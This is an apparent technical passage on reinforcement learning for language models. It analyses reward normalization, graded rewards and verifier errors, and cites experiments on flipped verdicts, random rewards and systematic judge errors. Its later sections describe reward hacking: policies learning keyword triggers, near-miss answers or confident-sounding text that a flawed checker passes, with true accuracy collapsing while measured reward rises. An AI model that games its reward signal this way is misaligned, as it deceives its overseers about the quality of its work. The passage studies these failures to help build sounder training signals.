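| Method | h(p) | Slope at p = 0.01 | Slope at p = 0.5 | Slope at p = 0.99 |
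|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Imitating only correct samples | log p | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Dividing by the variance | log(p/(1 − p)) | 101 | 4 | 101 |

Imitating correct samples strongly favours hard prompts but gives no extra weight to a rule that the policy already follows 99% of the time. The preference for hard prompts is weaker with fewer samples. With eight samples per prompt, the slope at p = 0.01 is 7.7, compared with 100 for unlimited samples, because most sets of eight contain no correct sample to imitate.

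A developer can train for a different function of the success probability p by changing the weights on the rollouts. *ANCORA* (2026) divides the advantage by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation, so training approximately maximizes log p. A lone success among eight rollouts then has eight times the weight it would have without the division. The gradient of log p is the sum over all k of the gradient of pass@k divided by k, so this method gives some weight to success within any number of attempts.

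For a single prompt, all these functions have the same maximum, p = 1. A policy flexible enough to solve every prompt would also reach the same optimum under each function. The choice of function matters when improving on one prompt hurts another, or when training stops early. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of them to the plain success rate.

A KL penalty makes the differences permanent because it holds the policy near its starting point. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) calculates that, under a strong penalty of weight λ, the best policy's KL divergence from the initial policy is about p(1 − p)/(2λ²) with the raw reward and 1/(2λ²) with the normalized one. Normalization therefore allows about the same movement on every prompt, whatever its difficulty.

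### When finer grades add contrast

Suppose a test suite has ten tests, and each of eight programs passes between two and seven of them. A rule that requires all ten gives every program a reward of 0. Scoring each program by the fraction of tests it passes produces different rewards, so training can begin.

Replacing yes-or-no verdicts with graded scores does not automatically increase reward variance. *SCOPE* (2026) notes that a score between 0 and 1 with mean μ has a variance of at most μ(1 − μ), and that yes-or-no verdicts reach this maximum. A graded score helps when it moves the mean away from 0 or 1, or when it separates outputs that would get the same verdict under a strict pass mark.

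Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, each with its own logit, and the policy meets each one independently with the same probability. The developer can reward the fraction of criteria met, or give a reward of 1 only when the policy meets all ten.

| | Each criterion met 50% of the time | Each criterion met 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient per criterion, fraction met | 0.025 | 0.0048 |
| Gradient per criterion, all ten required | 0.0005 | 0.030 |
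| Rollouts for a 10% relative error, fraction met | 900 | 2,600 |
| Rollouts for a 10% relative error, all ten required | 102,000 | 1,800 |

When the policy meets about half of the criteria, rewarding the fraction of criteria met gives a gradient 51 times larger than the strict verdict, which requires all of them, and needs about a hundredth as many rollouts. The two gradients are equal when the policy meets each criterion 77% of the time. At 95%, the strict verdict gives the larger gradient and slightly less relative noise. A developer could therefore start with the fraction and switch to the strict verdict later.

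Partial credit also changes which policy earns the most reward. An agent that always passes nine of ten tests earns 0.9. Another that passes all ten in 80% of its attempts and none in the rest earns 0.8 on average, although only the second agent ever produces a working program.

He and colleagues got no task gradient from exact match when they trained their conversation agents, so they switched to F1, a graded measure of word overlap. The best of three trained versions improved F1 only slightly, from 0.119 to 0.131 on one benchmark and from 0.141 to 0.155 on another. When a language model graded the answers from 1 to 5, that version scored 3.22 and 3.36, slightly below the untrained model's 3.27 and 3.39. F1, the new reward, was the only measure that improved, but training lasted only about 100 steps, so this is a weak test of what training on F1 could achieve.

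A yes-or-no reward also can't teach a model to state how confident it is. Suppose one of two options is right 70% of the time, and the policy's probability of choosing an option serves as its stated confidence in that option. A 0/1 reward is highest on average when the policy always chooses the likelier option, so training pushes the stated confidence in that option toward 100%. *SanSi* (2026) subtracts the stated probability of the chosen option from the reward. Training then settles at 70%, where both options earn zero on average.

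This correction works because the score-function estimator treats the subtracted probability as a constant. Training would settle at 60% if it followed the full gradient of the corrected reward. In three runs, the corrected reward gave lower calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy) than supervised training did, with similar accuracy.

### When finer grades add noise

A judge that scores essays to two decimal places may not distinguish them that finely. Suppose the true quality of a group's essays has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.03. Only 10% of the variance in the scores then reflects quality. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, this group has as much influence as one whose quality has a standard deviation of 0.3, where 99% of the variance reflects quality.

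*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the division with a reward model trained on human preferences, which gives dense, noisy scores. Removing the division improved the quality and diversity of the answers. On mathematics problems with exact yes-or-no rewards, removing it made little difference. Rounding the scores to pass or fail is a less reliable remedy. It removes the noise from the scores of answers far from the pass mark, but a small error near the mark can change the reward by a full point.

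*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two rollouts per prompt, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, so a graded score becomes a pairwise comparison.

Judges can also compare outputs in pairs, which may be easier than scoring them consistently. Suppose an output's reward is the share of the policy's other outputs that it beats. If the judge ranks the outputs consistently and without ties, the rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.29. The rewards therefore differ even when every output would fail an absolute test. They differ just as much when all outputs are equally good, in which case the ranking is arbitrary. The average reward is always one half, so the developer needs a separate test to tell whether the policy is improving.

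Comparisons also discard the size of each difference. An agent that deletes a customer's database ranks last in its group and gets a reward of 0. An agent whose only fault is untidy formatting gets the same reward if the rest of its group did better. To discourage the deletion more strongly, the developer needs to combine the ranking with an absolute penalty for severity.

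## Random errors in the verdict

People misread answers, test suites time out, and an AI judge can rate the same essay differently on two readings. If such errors don't depend on what the policy wrote, training averages them out but needs more rollouts.

Suppose a judge's rating equals the true reward plus an error that averages zero for every rollout. The error adds a term, error × score, to the gradient estimate. This term also averages zero, so the expected gradient stays the same. If the error has a standard deviation of τ, the variance of each estimate grows by τ² times the average squared score. A baseline cannot remove this noise because nobody can predict the error before the judge makes it.

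The number of extra rollouts that random judge errors require depends on how noisy the gradient estimate would be without them. Suppose the one-logit policy has a mean-reward baseline and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.5. At p = 0.01, reducing the estimate's relative error to 10% takes about 12,200 rollouts, compared with 9,700 for a perfect judge. At p = 0.5, the noisy judge needs 100 rollouts, while a perfect judge needs only one because the baseline removes all the noise from the estimate.

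A developer with a limited number of verdicts should usually use them on new rollouts rather than on second verdicts for the same rollouts. A second verdict on the same rollout reduces only the judge's error, while a new rollout also reduces sampling noise. Second verdicts help mainly when a rollout takes far more resources to produce than to judge, as in long agent tasks.

The error has to average zero for each kind of answer separately. If a judge overrates long answers and underrates short ones, the errors may average zero overall, but training with that judge still makes answers longer.

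### How flipped verdicts shrink the gradient

Errors in yes-or-no verdicts cannot average to zero for any single rollout, because an error always lowers the reward for a correct answer and raises it for an incorrect one. The gradient still keeps its direction under a simple condition.

Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the chance that the verifier passes a correct answer, and let FPR, the false-positive rate, be the chance that it passes an incorrect one. Their difference is Youden's index:

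J = TPR − FPR

A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that passes correct and incorrect answers equally often has J = 0, and one that passes incorrect answers more often has a negative J.

Now assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. If r is the true reward, 1 or 0, the average verdict on an answer is FPR + J r, which equals TPR for a correct answer and FPR for an incorrect one. Multiplying by the score and averaging over rollouts gives

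expected gradient = FPR × E[score] + J × E[r × score] = J ∇F

The first term vanishes because the score averages zero. The errors therefore multiply the gradient by J, which shortens it but does not change its direction. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. With the division, the factor is J times the ratio of the true rewards' standard deviation to the verdicts' standard deviation.

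If the noise stays the same while the gradient is multiplied by J, keeping the same relative error takes 1/J² times as many rollouts. A verifier that passes 80% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones has J = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so training with it takes about 2.8 times as many rollouts.

This rule works well near p = 0.5, but it can be badly wrong elsewhere, because errors also change how much the verdicts vary. In a large model, most parameters have little to do with correctness, and the noise in their gradients is roughly proportional to the variance of the verdicts. If q = FPR + Jp is the share of rollouts that pass, the number of rollouts grows by a factor of about

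q(1 − q) / [J² p(1 − p)]

The table applies this to three verifiers with J = 0.8, for which the simple rule gives 1.6.

| Rollouts needed, relative to a perfect verifier | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 20% of correct answers | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Passes 20% of incorrect answers | 26 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Errs on 10% of both | 15 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

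False positives are therefore costly on hard prompts, where incorrect answers are common, and false negatives are costly on easy ones.

### Most rewarded answers can be wrong

Suppose the policy answers correctly with probability p = 0.01, and the verifier passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. Of 1,000 rollouts, 10 are correct and 9 of those pass. Of the 990 incorrect ones, 99 pass. The verifier rewards 108 rollouts, and 92% of them are wrong.

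The expected gradient still pushes the policy toward correct answers, because 99% of all rollouts are wrong but only 92% of the rewarded ones are. With the average reward of 0.108 as the baseline, a correct answer has an average advantage of 0.792 and an incorrect one −0.008. The 99 rewarded wrong answers push the policy toward wrong answers, but the 891 rejected ones push it slightly harder the other way. For the one-logit policy, the expected gradient is 0.0079, which is 0.8 times the true gradient of 0.0099.

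The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that flags 90% of violations and 10% of harmless rollouts. If 1% of rollouts contain a violation, 92% of the flags are false alarms, but penalizing flagged rollouts still reduces violations. A developer who judged the monitor by its share of false alarms might discard a usable training signal.

False positives also make hard prompts look more informative than they are. In groups of eight at p = 0.01, they raise the share of mixed groups from 7.7% to 60%. In nearly nine out of ten of these groups, every passing answer is wrong, and filtering out groups with identical verdicts removes none of them.

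Methods that favour hard prompts are especially vulnerable to these errors. Budianu and Bejar point out in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown* that a method that upweights rare successes gives the most weight to a lone success on a hard prompt, even if the verifier passed that answer by mistake. The errors also weaken the intended preference for hard prompts. When the success rate p is 0.01, this verifier passes 10.8% of answers. GRPO and the method that imitates only correct answers both respond to the pass rate instead of p, so in very large groups GRPO's multiplier on the gradient falls from 10 to 2.6 and the other method's falls from 100 to 7.4.

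### Learning, drift and reversal

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether such errors change where training ends or only how long it takes. For the one-logit policy with learning rate η, the errors simply multiply the rate of change by J:

dp/dt = η J p²(1 − p)²

If J is positive, p rises toward 1 along the same path as with perfect verdicts, but takes 1/J times as long. If J is zero, the expected change is zero, and only sampling noise moves the policy. If J is negative, p falls toward 0.

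Rad and colleagues extend this result to GRPO and to policies with many correct and incorrect ways of answering. The sign of J still determines whether the total probability of incorrect answers shrinks or grows. Among the correct ways of answering, the one that starts out most common eventually dominates.

But with a KL penalty, random errors lower the final accuracy, however long training runs. The errors shrink the average reward gap between correct and incorrect answers from 1 to J, so under a penalty of weight λ, the one-logit policy's log-odds rise by J/λ instead of 1/λ. With λ = 0.2 and a start at p = 0.5, training ends at 99% for J = 1 and at 82% for J = 0.3. El Mansouri and colleagues likewise prove that, under a KL penalty, random errors lower GRPO's final accuracy but leave it above the starting point as long as J is positive.

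To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 10,239 Python problems, with groups of eight rollouts and no KL penalty. They treated the unit test results as the truth and flipped them at random. The table gives accuracy on 594 other problems after 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs. The model started at about 12.8%.

| J | Incorrect programs passed | Correct programs rejected | Final accuracy |
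|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the prediction in every row, but the speed does not. With J = −0.1, the policy should have worsened more slowly than it improved with J = 0.3, yet it lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy may write longer programs that exceed the length limit. The training software gives these programs a reward of 0, which could push J down further.

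The two rows with J = 0.3 show that false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues see this as support for their calculation of how fast errors disappear late in training. But that calculation predicts the opposite, because the error rate falls more slowly with false negatives (as 1/t) than without them (as 1/t²). It also applies only when nearly all answers are correct, and this policy never got near that level. The variance formula fits the result better. At a success rate of 12.8%, it predicts that the verifier with only false positives needs about 19 times as many rollouts as a perfect one, and the verifier with only false negatives about 4 times as many.

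The experiment also doesn't show that noisy training eventually catches up, because the accuracies still differed when it ended. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation closes the gap by training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, with randomly wrong verdicts and different numbers of rollouts per prompt. The accuracy gap persisted even with much more computation. However, extra rollouts per prompt only make the gradient estimate more precise. The expected gradient is still J times its normal size, so catching up may also take more updates or a higher learning rate.

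### Why the measured losses differ so much

In other experiments, the effects of random errors ranged from almost no harm to severe losses. In the table, J describes the artificial errors that each team added to correct verdicts.

| Experiment | J | Accuracy with correct verdicts | Accuracy with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 0.2 | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 0.3 | 52.8% | 52.6% |
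| El Mansouri and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.3 | 52.2% | 24.9% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.1 | 74.3% | 48.4% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.1 | 65.7% | 35.0% |

The first row comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), in which Lv, Xie and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions. When they reversed 50%, where J is zero, the model did not learn. They report the best accuracy at any point in training, while El Mansouri and colleagues report the final accuracy, so the comparison somewhat favors the first row.

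A larger reason for the small loss is that most of the improvement needed very little information about correctness. The model scored only 5% before training, but it reached 70.2% when Lv and colleagues rewarded it for phrases such as "first, I need to" without checking any answers. Because this reward worked almost as well as a perfect verifier, the task is a poor test of how much harm wrong verdicts do. The phrase reward later failed, when the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space for an answer.

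How the errors are distributed also matters. Lv and colleagues reversed all the verdicts on a question as a group, arguing that flipping individual verdicts would only slow training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports contrary evidence from coding tasks. Reversing up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

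Groups with identical verdicts probably explain this. If all eight answers in a group are correct, reversing every verdict produces eight failures, and GRPO still makes no update. If each verdict is instead flipped independently with a probability of 10%, 57% of such groups contain at least one false failure. GRPO gives a lone false failure an advantage of −2.6, so these groups add noise when they should produce no update.

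Differences between models are harder to explain. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on 30% of questions, although J = 0.4 predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weaker reasoning, which also limited it when all verdicts were correct. The variance formula partly explains this. With independent errors at that rate, training needs about 6 times as many rollouts at p = 0.5 but 29 times as many at p = 0.05. Weaker reasoning cannot explain all the differences, because with J = 0.3 the 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost 0.2 points on MATH while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 27.4.

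The largest loss, 30.7 points for Llama-3.2-1B, came from training with a fixed ten passes through the data, five rollouts per prompt, a KL penalty and no clipping. Clipping limits how far one batch can change the probability of an output. In a shorter test on the same model, El Mansouri and colleagues found that the usual clipping raised accuracy under noisy verdicts by about 6 points, so the lack of clipping probably accounts for part of the loss. Very tight clipping lowered accuracy.

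Gupta and Joshi also name the KL penalty as a possible cause, but its weight was only 0.01. For the one-logit policy with J = 0.1, that still allows the log-odds to rise by 10, enough to raise the probability from 50% to more than 99.9%. Limited training time is a more plausible cause.

Less accurate learned reward models often also produce smaller differences between ratings. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended questions with reward models that ranked 85%, 75% or 65% of answer pairs correctly. Training with the 85% model gave an advantage in net wins of only 4 points over training with the 75% model, but 25 points over training with the 65% model. The variance of the ratings also fell with accuracy, from 0.19 to 0.12 to 0.07, and they could not separate the effect of lower variance from the effect of wrong rankings.

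### Correcting the gradient for known error rates

If the developer knows both error rates, a backward correction can undo the shrinkage. It replaces each verdict with

(verdict − FPR) / J

For the verifier that errs on 10% of both correct and incorrect answers, the reward becomes 1.125 for a pass and −0.125 for a failure. A correct answer then earns 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 on average, and an incorrect one earns 0. The expected gradient again equals the true gradient.

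The correction adds no information about which answers are correct, and it enlarges the noise along with the gradient. A baseline already cancels the subtraction of FPR, so when the method uses the same error rates for all prompts and does not divide by the standard deviation, the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. A higher learning rate and a weaker KL penalty would produce the same update.

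This makes some of El Mansouri and colleagues' results surprising. With false-positive and false-negative rates of 20% and 30%, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B from 53.0% to 68.5%, above the 65.7% it reached with perfect verdicts. They suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, but they used one random seed, so chance may have contributed.

In standard GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the backward correction. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also estimate what the standard deviation would be without verifier errors, by subtracting the variance that the errors add. For Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K with error rates of 20% and 10%, accuracy was 75.7% without a correction, 75.4% with corrected verdicts alone, and 77.9% when the standard deviation was corrected too. Perfect verdicts gave 78.4%.

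With real reward models, the error rates had to be measured. For this, 20% of the training problems were set aside, and the numbers in half of the correct answers were altered to make them incorrect. One reward model passed 2% of the altered answers and rejected 39% of the correct ones. Correcting for these rates raised Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2%. An altered number may be easier to notice than the policy's own mistakes, so the false-positive rate during training could be higher than 2%.

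J also becomes harder to measure as it approaches zero. El Mansouri and colleagues used roughly 1,500 answers, which is enough to estimate J to within about 0.11 with 95% confidence. If the true value were 0.1, the developer could not rule out that the signal points the wrong way. Dividing by an estimate close to zero could also make the updates enormous.

*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate. It weights the scores so that the average update points in the right direction, but doesn't restore the update's full length. One such weighting gives a passing rollout a weight equal to the false-negative rate and a failing rollout that rate minus 1. With a false-negative rate of 10%, these weights are 0.1 and −0.9. The weight of a correct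 answer then averages 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and that of an incorrect one averages −J. In the plain estimator, this is the same as using TPR as the baseline, so the expected gradient is still J times the true one.

The false-negative rate is relatively easy to monitor during training. Gupta and Joshi report that sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small model is enough to estimate it. When an artificial verifier rejected correct answers because of their format, the forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. With real verifiers, the two corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule.

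Both corrections assume that every incorrect answer has the same chance of passing. They fail when the answer key contains the wrong answer the policy gives most often, because the verifier always passes that answer and rejects the correct one. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the forward correction did not help with such labels even when it used the true error rates, and only rechecking the labels worked.

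That kind of error can also make reinforcement learning look more robust than it is. In earlier experiments, training on answer keys reported to be 100% wrong reduced performance by only about 5%. Bridgewater (2026), an investment firm, attributes this result to contamination of the supposedly wrong data. In the study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 16.4% of the labels built from a model's wrong answers turned out to be correct.

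Reducing the errors directly avoids these assumptions. *TinyV* (2025) proves that false negatives reduce how much a GRPO policy can learn in each step. Its method uses a small language model to recheck only the answers that a rule rejects. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer, but the paper does not report how often the small model accepts wrong answers.

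### Random rewards that improved test scores

If a coin flip decides each verdict, J and the expected policy gradient are both zero, so training should leave average accuracy unchanged. But Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

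One explanation is that PPO and GRPO do not follow the exact policy gradient. They often make several updates with the same batch of rollouts and use clipping to ignore further changes once a token's probability has moved too far. With a common limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.012 before clipping stops the increase. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping can stop only its decreases, at 0.72. Random rewards push each token up and down equally often, but clipping removes only downward pushes for the common token, so the policy drifts toward tokens that were already likely.

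Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping amplified this habit and that the habit improved the model's answers. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cannot cause the drift by itself, because random rewards produce advantages unrelated to the text both before and after the division.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared algorithms on the same model. With random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under leave-one-out REINFORCE and under REBEL, a method that approximates the natural policy gradient. Accuracy changed considerably under PPO and GRPO, and GRPO improved the model with one random seed but made it worse with another. In a simple choice between two equally good actions, GRPO favoured the one that was more likely at the start, while plain REINFORCE did not. These results support the theory for the true gradient but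 also show that the drift does not reliably improve a model.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, that Qwen2.5 had probably seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. This contamination explains how accuracy on an old benchmark can rise without any new skill, but something else must move the policy toward the remembered answers. Clipping could do that, so the two explanations are compatible.

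A third group, whose work Gupta and Joshi also summarize, calculated that the clipping bias is too small to carry a useful signal. They also found that random rewards improved models outside the Qwen family, which contamination of Qwen2.5 cannot explain, and they argue that the strength of the initial model matters most. As with majority voting, concentrating probability on a model's most likely answers raises accuracy if those answers are mostly right.

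The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so comparing them does not show how much each cause contributes. Clipping alone is not enough to produce large gains, because Rad and colleagues also used GRPO with clipping and their policy gained only 0.6 points when J was zero. To measure how much of a policy's improvement came from the verifier's verdicts, a developer can train a second copy of the base model on random verdicts with the same algorithm and prompts, using several random seeds, and compare both on problems written after the base model was trained.

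## Errors that follow a pattern the policy can learn

If an AI judge overrates answers that sound confident, the policy can learn to sound confident. Collecting more verdicts does not average this error away, because the judge makes it on every confident-sounding answer.

Let r(y) be the true reward of a rollout and e(y) the judge's average error on it. The expected gradient is then

E[(r(y) + e(y)) × score] = ∇E[r(y)] + ∇E[e(y)]

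The expected update is the gradient of the true reward plus the gradient of the judge's average error. The second term pushes the policy toward behaviour the judge overrates and away from behaviour it underrates. More rollouts make the estimate of this sum more precise but do not remove the error. If the judge flips labels at random, at rates that depend only on whether the output is correct, the error's gradient is J − 1 times the true gradient, where J is the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. When J is positive, such errors shorten the update without changing its direction. If the errors depend on other features of the output, their gradient can point in any direction.

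*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls errors of this second kind systematic. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

### Three behaviours instead of two

The one-logit policy could only be right or wrong. Suppose instead that the policy has three behaviours, each with its own logit. A correct answer has probability c and reward 1. An ordinary wrong answer has reward 0. A third behaviour, with probability x, is also wrong, but the verifier passes it a fraction b of the time. The average reward is R = c + bx, and the exact gradients are

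correct answer: c(1 − R)

rewarded error: x(b − R)

The error's logit rises as long as b exceeds the average reward R, so even an error that seldom passes can spread early in training, when R is low. The error gains on the correct answer if x(b − R) is larger than c(1 − R). When the error always passes, this condition reduces to x > c, and the behaviour that starts out more common wins, as Rad and colleagues found for competing correct answers. The table shows the results of following the exact gradient in four cases, each starting with 70% ordinary wrong answers.

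| Correct at start | Rewarded error at start | How often the error passes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 100% | Error peaks at 17%, then slowly fades |
| 10% | 20% | 100% | Correct answers peak at 17%, then slowly fade |
| 10% | 20% | 80% | Error peaks at about 60%, then correct answers take over |
| 10% | 20% | 50% | Error peaks at about 38%, then correct answers take over |

In the second row, the verifier initially passes 22% of wrong answers, so J is 0.78. If those errors were random, the policy would learn at 78% of the normal speed. Because they follow a pattern the policy can learn, accuracy rises from 10% to 17% and then falls toward zero, while the measured reward rises throughout. A KL penalty would help somewhat, because the best policy under it keeps correct answers and wrong answers that pass at their starting ratio. With a weak penalty, accuracy would end near 33%.

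In the last two rows, the average reward eventually exceeds b, which gives the error a negative advantage. With a finite number of rollouts, the policy can recover only if it is still producing some correct answers by then.

### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues added errors to a perfect checker for sums of long decimal numbers. They used a variant of GRPO to train two base models, Qwen3-1.7B (about 20% accurate at the start) and OLMo3-7B (about 16%), for 500 updates. The table gives their accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

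| Error added to the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing keyword A | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing keyword B | 0.6% | 2.0% |

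Under the near-miss rule, the checker was passing almost every wrong answer by about update 50. Nearly all rollouts then had the same reward, so the policy had little contrast to learn from, and accuracy levelled off.

The two keywords had different effects because the models learned the style of answer that came with each word. Keyword A appeared in answers with sound working, so accuracy stopped improving but did not collapse. Keyword B appeared in answers that imitated a calculation, and training replaced real arithmetic with this imitation.

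To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues defined a pattern's conditional advantage as the average true advantage of the rollouts that contain it. A positive value means that the pattern tends to accompany correct answers. They then ran about 60 training runs on OLMo, each with a checker that passed any answer containing one particular three-word phrase. Four of the phrases illustrate the results:

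| Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Product | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 0.02 |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.011 | 0.72 |
| 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.033 | 0.68 |

Gupta and Joshi say that the loss of accuracy in the experiment follows the product of conditional advantage and starting frequency. The product does identify the collapse, which happened with a common phrase that accompanied wrong answers, but it does not rank the other three phrases by harm. The rarer phrase with a negative conditional advantage did almost no harm because it disappeared as the policy improved. Both phrases with positive conditional advantages spread along with correct answers until the checker passed nearly everything.

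How reliably an error is rewarded also matters. When keyword B was rewarded only 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about 100 updates. At 50%, neither model exploited the error, and training was only slightly slower than normal. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses the true rewards, so it does not depend on how often the error is rewarded. The three-behaviour example gives a better explanation, since lowering b reduces the error's own reward.

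A checker with a lower error rate can produce a worse outcome. A checker that passed near misses on only one side of the correct value made fewer errors at the start than one that passed them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. A one-sided rule rewards consistent overestimation or underestimation.

Developers can therefore learn little about exploitable errors from a verifier's error rate measured before training. They also need to know which outputs the verifier gets wrong and how often the policy writes them. For example, an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote keyword B during training and learned about as well as it did with a perfect checker. The main pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but all of these runs used the same arithmetic task with artificial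 errors.

### Errors that do not become a general habit

Some systematic errors reward a different wrong answer on each prompt, so the policy has no single behavior to learn. Weak unit tests, for example, pass the same faulty program every time, but only on one task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model on 250 MBPP tasks. One version used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 additional tests per task instead.

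The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the model trained with the additional tests did only 0.2 points better on other tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong was at its long-run level from the first updates. The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, so training apparently selected existing mistakes instead of teaching new ones.

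The experiment may understate the harm from weak tests, because only about 48% of the programs that Zhang counted as false positives were actually wrong, and training lasted just 400 updates. Two other small models gave similar results.

Wrong answer keys do more damage when they match the model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, collected apparently incorrect answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, removed those that turned out to be right, and trained the same model on the rest as if they were correct. With 10% wrong labels, accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with clean data, and with 100% it was 9.8 points lower. Training on only wrong labels did no better than rewarding the answer's format alone. Given several attempts per problem, the model solved fewer problems than it had before training.

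The model earned 149% more reward on these wrong labels than on the correct ones because it already tended to give the wrong answers. The error is therefore easy to exploit on each individual problem, although Gupta and Joshi list these labels among errors that the policy cannot exploit. The damage probably stayed gradual because the wrong answers had little in common, so learning one did not help the model earn reward on other problems.

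Human mistakes caused similar losses. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples that ask a model to turn a question into a database query, and found errors in 62% of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

False rejections are usually less harmful than false acceptances, since they withhold reward from correct answers without giving it to wrong ones. If the policy can write a correct answer in a form the verifier accepts, training moves it to that form. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic improved after a delay. But if a verifier rejects every answer in a subject, no form earns a reward, and the policy learns nothing about that subject.

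*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) finds such patterns before training by rewriting reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms, so every rejection by a checker must be an error. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites.

### Training on the policy's own votes

Majority-vote labels are wrong whenever the policy's most common answer is wrong, yet training on them can produce large gains at first. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models directly on benchmark questions without the correct answers, using the most common answer among 64 responses as the label. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% and Llama-3.1-8B from 4.6% to 10.0%, while a Mistral model fell from 0.8% to zero.

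At the start, only 37% of the labels on AIME were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them didn't match the label even when it was wrong, so they correctly received no reward. Zuo and colleagues see this as a reason the method works.

However, the gradient can point the wrong way even when most rewards are correct. Suppose the policy gives one particular wrong answer 17% of the time, the correct answer 5% of the time, and scattered wrong answers otherwise. If the vote picks the 17% answer, 78% of the rewards are correct, but every rewarded rollout is wrong. J is −0.18, so training on that question lowers accuracy.

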